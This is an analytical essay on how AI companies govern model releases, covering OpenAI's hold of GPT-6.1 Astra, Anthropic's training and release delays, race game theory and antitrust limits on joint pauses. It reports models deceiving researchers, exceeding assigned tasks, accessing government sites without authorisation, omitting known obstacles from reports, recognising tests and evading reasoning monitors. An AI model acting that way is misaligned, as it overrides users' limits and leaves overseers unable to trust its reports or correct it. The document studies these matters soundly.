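The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic and the power to elect a majority of its directors. Its influence on any one launch is indirect. Trustees who thought the board was neglecting safety could replace directors over time, but a new director would probably arrive long after the launch. The Trust is better suited to choosing directors who will take safety seriously than to judging whether a particular model should be released.

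Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose directors oversee many other businesses. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left release decisions to internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. These bodies are made up of executives and other employees, rather than Alphabet's directors. If a model reached a critical capability level, Google DeepMind would make it generally available only after the appropriate body had judged the case for its safety adequate.

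Under these 2025 terms, none of the three companies required its directors to approve individual releases. Anthropic's board and Trust received the evidence before the company went ahead, similar to the briefing at OpenAI. OpenAI's committee had the clearest published power to stop a launch. Google DeepMind had the firmest approval step, but people inside the company controlled it.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra hold

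OpenAI had already delayed GPT-6 Astra that summer. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level. OpenAI published the system card two days later and planned to follow with GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October launch. According to the summary in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. But in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks.

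OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The two are closely connected because a persistent model is useful for finding another way when something blocks it, but the obstacle may be a deliberate restriction.

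Deception makes it harder to catch a model that does more than the user authorised. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, explained that staying within scope means doing only what the user has authorised. Accurate reporting means telling the user what the model did, including anything it could not complete. A user can correct a model that oversteps and reports it, but if the model hides what it did, the user may not find out until the damage appears somewhere else.

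Some outlets called the decision a delay and others a cancellation, and both are partly right. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI gave up on the October release but said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. A base model comes from the first and longest stage of training, and developers then train it further to shape its behaviour. OpenAI therefore kept the expensive base model and went back to work on its behaviour.

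A week before the hold, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That was a separate decision affecting future models, while the Astra hold affected a model that was nearly ready for customers.

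### Seven weeks to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the hold. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives precise dates for the last part of that period.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it is holding GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 October | SecureBio gives OpenAI its preliminary findings |
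| 6 November | OpenAI sends updated versions intended for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

SecureBio had 18 days between access and its final report, compared with a disclosed 8 days of testing for GPT-5.5 in April. The extra time was useful. SecureBio tested several versions, including an early one without the automated filters that normally check for biological misuse. That version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous biological material. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would have encountered the weakness only if the filters had failed.

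The schedule also illustrates the problem with a right to delay. SecureBio delivered its final report on a Friday, and the launch was the following Tuesday. Directors would have had a weekend and one working day to read the report before the launch. They could have seen the preliminary findings earlier, if managers passed them on.

It is less clear how far OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which goes through the highlights of the system card, reports that the new Astra and the cheaper Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that imitate long tasks. They were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI took that fault seriously enough to include a section headed "Blocker Deception" in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

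These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, not with the version OpenAI held. Jackson reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had been more prone than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its task. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had probably reversed much of the decline but had not clearly improved on the model already on sale. The new model was somewhat worse at honest reporting, which is close to the original concern.

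The standard may therefore have been whether a new model behaved roughly as well as the last one. That is a sensible minimum, but not a very demanding one here, because GPT-6 Astra had itself done worse than its predecessors in AISI's simulations. OpenAI still kept Astra on the market while holding back its successor.

Other findings make equal test scores less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work, so Astra's real behaviour could have got worse while its scores stayed level. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on harder-to-trust tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion may be too strong, since nobody can measure how much the model's awareness changed its scores, but the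 findings are a fair reason not to treat the two models as equally safe.

The clearest changes were to the safeguards around the model. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. It was also the company's first release rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened its internal security. After finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak, it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the day after the launch, divides the company's protections by stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse after release.

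Stronger safeguards can justify releasing a model that still has faults, since a good monitor can block a harmful action the model attempts. They are less effective against misleading reports to users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for customers' hardest projects, which are presumably also the projects where it is hardest to notice that a report has left something out.

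### Anthropic's three delays

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed three delays. They applied to different stages of a model's life and had different conditions for ending.

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Condition or date for ending |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers improve |
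| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | It wanted more testing, monitoring and control | No published date |
| Pretraining of its next model | It wanted better security and alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

Misuse classifiers are automated filters that try to recognise and block dangerous requests or answers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the pause in general release had pushed back some launches. The pause is the measure closest to the Astra hold, but Anthropic acted because it had found its defences against misuse too weak, whereas OpenAI had found that a model itself behaved badly.

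A pause in general release also doesn't have to stop all access. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available by invitation in April and could do the same with a model it considers too risky for the public. The quoted passage does not include the names of the delayed models or the date the pause began. Since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the pause either began after that date or did not cover that model the whole time.

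Anthropic limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei described this limit in the past tense, so it may have ended before the essay appeared. Unlike a release delay, it addressed risks inside the company.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, so it held back a model that did not yet exist. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced the delay. He wrote that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by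 January.

Press reports emphasised different parts of the essay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) led with pretraining, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the pause in general release. The six-week delay applied only to pretraining, but Johnson confused the two measures and wrote that a model's public release was six weeks late. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) distinguished the launches from the pretraining delay.

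Lotz also describes a smaller experiment: after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Two weeks is long enough for a safety committee to meet and read something, but as described, the company can continue afterward without anyone's approval.

Outsiders cannot easily check the pretraining delay. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that faking such a public commitment would be serious enough for someone inside to reveal it. Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Johnson, and they could perhaps confirm when pretraining stopped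 and started. A delayed launch is somewhat easier to verify because customers can see whether the model is available, but they cannot see the launch date the company originally planned.

### Could companies live with delays this long?

The Astra hold lasted about as long as the average wait for a board that meets quarterly, which is 45 days. OpenAI confirmed the hold on 28 September and released a successor 50 days later. It had planned to launch Astra in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than it had intended, depending on the exact date planned. Anthropic's pretraining delay was similar, at 42 days or more.

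A leading company can survive a delay of this length, even to its best model, but this doesn't show that it could accept the same delay for every model. OpenAI held one version because tests had found specific faults, and it used the time to work on them. A model that had passed its tests would gain much less from a seven-week wait. OpenAI also kept releasing other models during the hold, including GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A rule requiring a board meeting before every major release might have delayed those as well.

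The hold also suggests that pre-deployment testing can stop a launch late in the process. OpenAI gave up the October date one day before its annual conference for software developers. This is evidence that a company with a launch date won't always explain away a bad result. But it is only one case, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many poor results the company accepted in other models.

### Did the directors take part?

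For the Astra hold, Beaumont attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and quotes Jain. Jackson describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without outsiders. Neither mentions Kolter or his committee. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's collection but said that people need a way to find out how companies make such choices. (He and Jackson also want independent oversight, so that companies do not decide alone.)

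The simplest explanation is that staff found the faults and OpenAI's leaders accepted their advice. The leaders had the authority to do so without the board. The early reports don't mention the committee, but that is weak evidence that it stayed out, because Kolter had said in 2025 that its proceedings were confidential.

The committee might not have received a briefing on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI promised to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, but if managers abandon a model before asking anyone to approve its launch, there may be no release to discuss. A well-run process would produce many such cases, in which staff catch a problem and directors hear about it at the next meeting.

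Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that "we" had made the decisions. He is also a director, so at least one director knew about them. The published passages on the three delays mention neither a board vote nor a role for the Trust. Anthropic's shares had started trading only 11 days before the essay appeared, and its directors were presumably in frequent contact while preparing for the listing. They may well have discussed delays that affected future products, but this is a guess.

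Managers at both companies also supported the hold in public. A board's power matters most when managers want to launch and directors do not. Neither case involved a known disagreement of that kind, so neither shows whether OpenAI's committee would get its evidence in time, whether it would use its right to delay, or how the company's leaders would respond. The pause in training raises a further question, because the authority OpenAI described in 2024 was to delay releases. It is unclear whether the committee could also stop training against the leaders' wishes.

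OpenAI could answer part of this without publishing the committee's discussions. In each system card, the company could state what date the committee received the test results, whether the committee saw the final versions of outside reports, and whether it approved the launch, delayed it or took no action. For GPT-6.2 Astra, these details would show whether the directors had the evidence before 17 November.

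## What does waiting cost a company whose rivals do not wait?

A company that delays a model on its own bears all the losses from the delay, but whether the world becomes any safer depends largely on its rivals. Customers who want the strongest model can buy one elsewhere, which leaves the company with less money for computers and safety research. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems may leave. Lawmakers and other developers may stop listening to a company that has fallen behind.

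Meanwhile, total risk may barely change. Suppose that a fraction f of the held model's use moves to a rival's model, which causes k times as much harm per use. During the wait,

harm with the delay / harm without it = f × k.

If 80% of the use moves to an equally safe model, harm falls by 20%. If the rival's model is one and a half times as harmful, harm is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as high, a rise of 20%. (This calculation leaves out any faults the company fixes during the wait, which would reduce harm after the launch.) The case against waiting is therefore strongest for a company that is more careful than its rivals. But the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that every company may believe it is the more careful one and decide not to wait.

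RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's pretraining delay, argued that a careful company would be making a bad bet by stopping if AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when that company moves fast, but a 60% chance when someone else does. This is a good argument against leaving the race permanently, but a much weaker one against waiting a few weeks, after which the careful company may still be ahead.

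A dispute in 2026 shows how quickly rivals can step in, though it concerned contract terms, not a release. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes how Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February a presidential directive told federal agencies to suspend use of Anthropic's technology, and the company said the restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 1 May the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks. Investors still backed Anthropic, which by the end of May had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

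### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects precautions. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

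A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds instead, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is low, a team can overtake a more skilled one by skimping on safety.

The paper's solutions are Nash equilibria, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same s. Each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also costs it ε/n, because it makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway.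 Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, s rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

The table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 2 and adds two other cases. Each team knows only its own capability when information is private, and knows every team's capability when it is public.

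| Teams | Enmity | Disaster, no information | Disaster, private information | Disaster, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger rises with enmity and, in this table, with the number of teams. The paper's most surprising result is that danger also rises when teams know more about their own strength or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble than a team that doesn't know. There are exceptions, such as when skill matters a great deal and information is private. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to win a race with many teams.

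Public information is probably the closest case to today's industry, since companies advertise their models' test scores. In that case the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). To win, it would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so it could expect slightly less than s − Δ. It has no reason to do this as long as

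s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ / e.

The further ahead the leader is, therefore, the more precautions it can take without losing its lead. This result is more useful for release decisions than the disaster percentages, which were calculated from invented numbers.

The race model has one finish line and one winner. Real AI companies release products repeatedly, and several make money at the same time, so coming second with one release is much less serious than losing the whole race. That should weaken the pressure to skimp on safety. But real companies can also lose staff and investors by waiting, which the race model leaves out. It also gives teams no reward for being known as careful.

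### A game for two companies

A smaller game makes it easier to see what such a reward could do. Two companies, A and B, each have a finished model and must choose whether to wait for a safety review or ship at once. The invented scores combine profit with the benefit of a safer world. Each cell lists A's score first, then B's.

| | B waits | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A ships | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

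If B waits, A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by waiting. Shipping is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both companies ship and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. This prisoner's dilemma is the simplest form of the race-to-the-bottom view.

Now suppose that any company that waits gains 1.5 in reputation, through easier recruitment or more trusting customers.

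| | B waits | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 4 |
| A ships | 4, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A now gets 4.5 by waiting and 4 by shipping. If B ships, A gets 2.5 by waiting and 2 by shipping. Waiting is therefore better for A whatever B does, even without an agreement or law. The gain has to be larger than 1, because a company gives up 1 by waiting in either column of the first table. With a gain of 0.5, both would still ship.

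The outcome also depends on who gets the gain. A reputation for caution may be worth something only when others are less cautious. If a company earns the 1.5 only when it waits alone, A does better by shipping when B waits (4 against 3) and by waiting when B ships (2.5 against 2), so the stable outcome is that one company waits and the other ships. If instead waiting earns nothing, but a company that ships alone loses 1.5 in reputation, its score falls from 4 to 2.5. It is then stable for both companies to wait or for both to ship, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

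### Is the reward for caution large enough?

Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" implies that the reward is often large enough. He defines it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He describes a similar effect among customers and in the media.

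Some written evidence supports him. Companies do copy each other's safety practices, and governments sometimes copy them too. OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes to its 2025 Preparedness Framework that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's policy and that a Meta framework had informed its criteria. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces parts of the later laws in California, New York and Europe to company frameworks of this kind.

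But publishing a report sets a company back much less than launching late. In the game, copying a report may give up 0.2 to gain 0.5, while waiting gives up 1. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead for its mission, but his essay doesn't estimate what the company gained in recruits or customers. The fear of losing staff can also push a company towards caution. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit in September and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

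The two-company game omits a drawback of the race to the top. Amodei concedes that the race works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore sets off two races, one towards better practices and another towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He notes that a company in second place can still run the race towards better practices. He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices to show that they would fit in, which could mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

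Both races are probably real, but they affect different decisions. Competition for staff and reputation seems strong enough to lead more companies to run evaluations, issue reports and publish commitments. There is little evidence yet that it can make up for what a company loses by delaying a release for a long time.

### How competition entered the safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written their rivals' behaviour into their safety frameworks. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which accompanied the April revision, the company described what might happen if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It set itself four conditions. It would

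- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had actually changed,
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly,
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI's reason is "Marginal risk", the framework's heading for this subject. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, a strict safeguard on OpenAI's model prevents less harm than it otherwise would. OpenAI also pointed to the growing number of companies producing frontier models.

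Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found safety experts divided over the revision as a whole. Several praised its clearer risk categories. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause signalled that none of the company's promises were "carved in stone", and that it foreshadowed a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said the race was speeding up.

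The conditions make the clause narrower than this criticism suggests. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause, and it could not be less careful than its least careful rival, though it could come close. Each company could also easily pass the assessment of overall risk, because one more model adds little risk once several dangerous ones are available. If four companies reasoned this way, each might be right that its own model added little while the total risk kept growing. OpenAI would also make the assessment itself, when it had a commercial reason to want a particular answer.

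Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its commitment to pause if its protections fell behind. According to GovAI, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, had committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

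The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." This makes little practical difference at the lower danger levels. Anthropic expected to meet the industry standard anyway for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The difference is larger for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommended that every developer of such a model make a strong case that even the best-resourced states could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself promised ambitious security research, thorough monitoring of its own development work and published reports, but did not guarantee a level of safety.

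Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up a firm promise because of what rivals might do, before any of them had done it. Giving it up early can reasonably be defended, since a company that breaks a promise under pressure damages trust in all its promises, but this promise was meant for exactly the moment when keeping it would hurt the company.

Anthropic kept some commitments to follow the stricter industry recommendations where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. Version 3.4 of its policy, dated 8 July 2026, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival's are weak. Both policies depend on knowing what other companies are doing, which is hard to find out from outside.

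After the revision, Anthropic was no longer required to pause but still could. Nine months later, the company delayed pretraining its next model without waiting for others to do the same.

### How far apart are the companies?

Amodei called that six-week delay "very substantial" because the gap between leading American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve. These are one chief executive's estimates, and he had reason to make his company's sacrifice look large. They are also rough upper limits, so the usual gaps may be smaller.

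If "a few months" means three, a company with a typical large lead over another American company would lose about half of it by waiting six weeks, or by waiting the average 45 days for a quarterly board meeting. With monthly committee meetings, the average wait would use up only a sixth. A company six to twelve months ahead of a Chinese rival would lose between an eighth and a quarter of its lead in 45 days. Chinese competition is therefore a poor argument against waiting a few weeks, though it would be a much better one against pausing for a year.

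The cost in capability is easier to picture with METR's finding, which Felstead cites, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. Over six weeks, or 42 days,

growth = 2^(42/122) ≈ 1.27.

If a rival kept working during the wait, its models could complete tasks about 27% longer than before. That improvement would be noticeable but not transformative, even allowing for METR's recent trouble measuring the strongest models.

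Requiring directors' approval before release hurts a company's competitive position much less than requiring it before training. A company that waits 45 days before each release but keeps training stays 45 days behind, however many models it launches. If it instead delays the start of training by six weeks for each new generation, and each generation depends on the last, it is 24 weeks behind after four generations, which would use up almost all of a six-month lead.

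Even a constant lag costs sales. Google and OpenAI made at least 15 launches between them in the year to December 2026, so a 45-day wait by Anthropic would have coincided with an average of

15 × 45 / 365 ≈ 1.8

rival launches. Many of those were small or cheap models that would not have tempted customers away from Anthropic's best. Others might have. During OpenAI's autumn hold, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 eight days before OpenAI's replacement model was ready.

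No public figures show how many customers either company lost through its delays. The two cases are also an imperfect test because the delays came close together, and a company loses less by waiting when its main rival has just waited too. RogerDearnaley observed that OpenAI had already slowed by about as much as Anthropic was now proposing to. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety projects. Losing their work on new capabilities may hurt Anthropic more than the six weeks.

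### The calls to slow together

If every leading company waits, none of them loses its place. In *When AI Builds Itself*, a report published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public discussion it wanted.

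In July, senior employees at several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*).

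The most prominent call came on 12 September from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone.
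2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei believed that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of that length would be about ten times as long as any that OpenAI or Anthropic has announced.

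Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing development, according to Gibson. None of these reported responses included a date, a limit or a way of checking. They did not yet amount to what Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had told Fortune (2026) ten days earlier that the industry needed: "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

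Critics asked who would benefit from a joint slowdown, which could preserve the leader's position and make it harder for newcomers to compete. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. Fudan University's analysis of the June proposal raises the same suspicion, since Anthropic filed for its listing three days before publishing the proposal and launched Claude Fable 5 five days after.

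This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the terms, but a weaker reason to reject the idea. The leader also gives up the most by waiting alone, so its offer to wait if others do is consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest. A better test of its sincerity would be whether it accepts terms that burden it, such as outside checks on its own training.

Checking compliance is the hardest part of an agreement about training, because companies can train models out of sight in private data centres, as Fudan University notes. An agreement about releases would be easier to check. Companies could agree to leave a minimum time between final test results and launch, and check each other's compliance from dated reports, provided that someone trustworthy confirmed the dates.

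### What antitrust law allows

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok sued the companies behind them in federal court in California. They claim to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

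They rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harms. Courts condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

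Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

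He compares three versions of a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a failed safety test triggers a pause.

| Version | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who can trigger pauses | More defensible than a formal agreement, but one company's failure still restricts another's output |
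| The companies formally agree to pause | High, with a danger of outright condemnation |

The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Looser cooperation carries some legal risk too. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warned that fear of antitrust action could deter companies even from testing models together or sharing safety information.

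Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The subscribers do not oppose companies asking for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, which makes early help from his administration unlikely.

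Amodei and Altman were talking about different steps, so they disagree less than it seems. A company can give evaluators access, lengthen its testing or delay its own models without anyone's permission. But it probably needs legal protection before it agrees with rivals on how fast models may improve. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption and suggests official guidance on when courts should weigh a safety pause under the rule of reason. A law that required companies to stop at set danger levels would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

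Boards face little legal risk if each decides independently to make releases wait for its approval, but they would be at risk if they agreed on a common waiting period. Anthropic's conditional commitments fall between these cases. A company that publicly promises to follow a stricter standard if its rivals do has not made an agreement with them, but the September lawsuit shows how readily lawyers will treat a favourable public reply as an agreement.

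## Are fewer, larger releases safer than many small ones?

A company that waits before each release but keeps training makes as much progress as before. If it also merges releases to save its directors' time, that progress reaches the public in bigger jumps. At METR's rate of one doubling in task length about every four months, a model released a month after its predecessor would complete tasks about 19% longer. One released three months after would complete tasks

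2^(91/122) ≈ 1.68

times as long, a jump of 68%. OpenAI has argued for years that small jumps are safer, which would make a slow release cadence a danger in itself.

### The case for small steps

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, gives two reasons. The company gains experience of running its systems in the real world, and people and institutions get time to adapt "while the stakes are relatively low". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person.)

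OpenAI made the argument more fully two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. Developers would then learn little about AGI from earlier models, and could prepare only by treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, it argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

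OpenAI's example of the older attitude was GPT-2, which it at first withheld from the public in 2019 for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputed this account, arguing that GPT-2's gradual release, which began with a smaller version, was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Fortune (2025) reported his larger complaint, that OpenAI's new account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That is a separate question from the size of the steps, since a company can take small steps and still demand good evidence of safety before each one.

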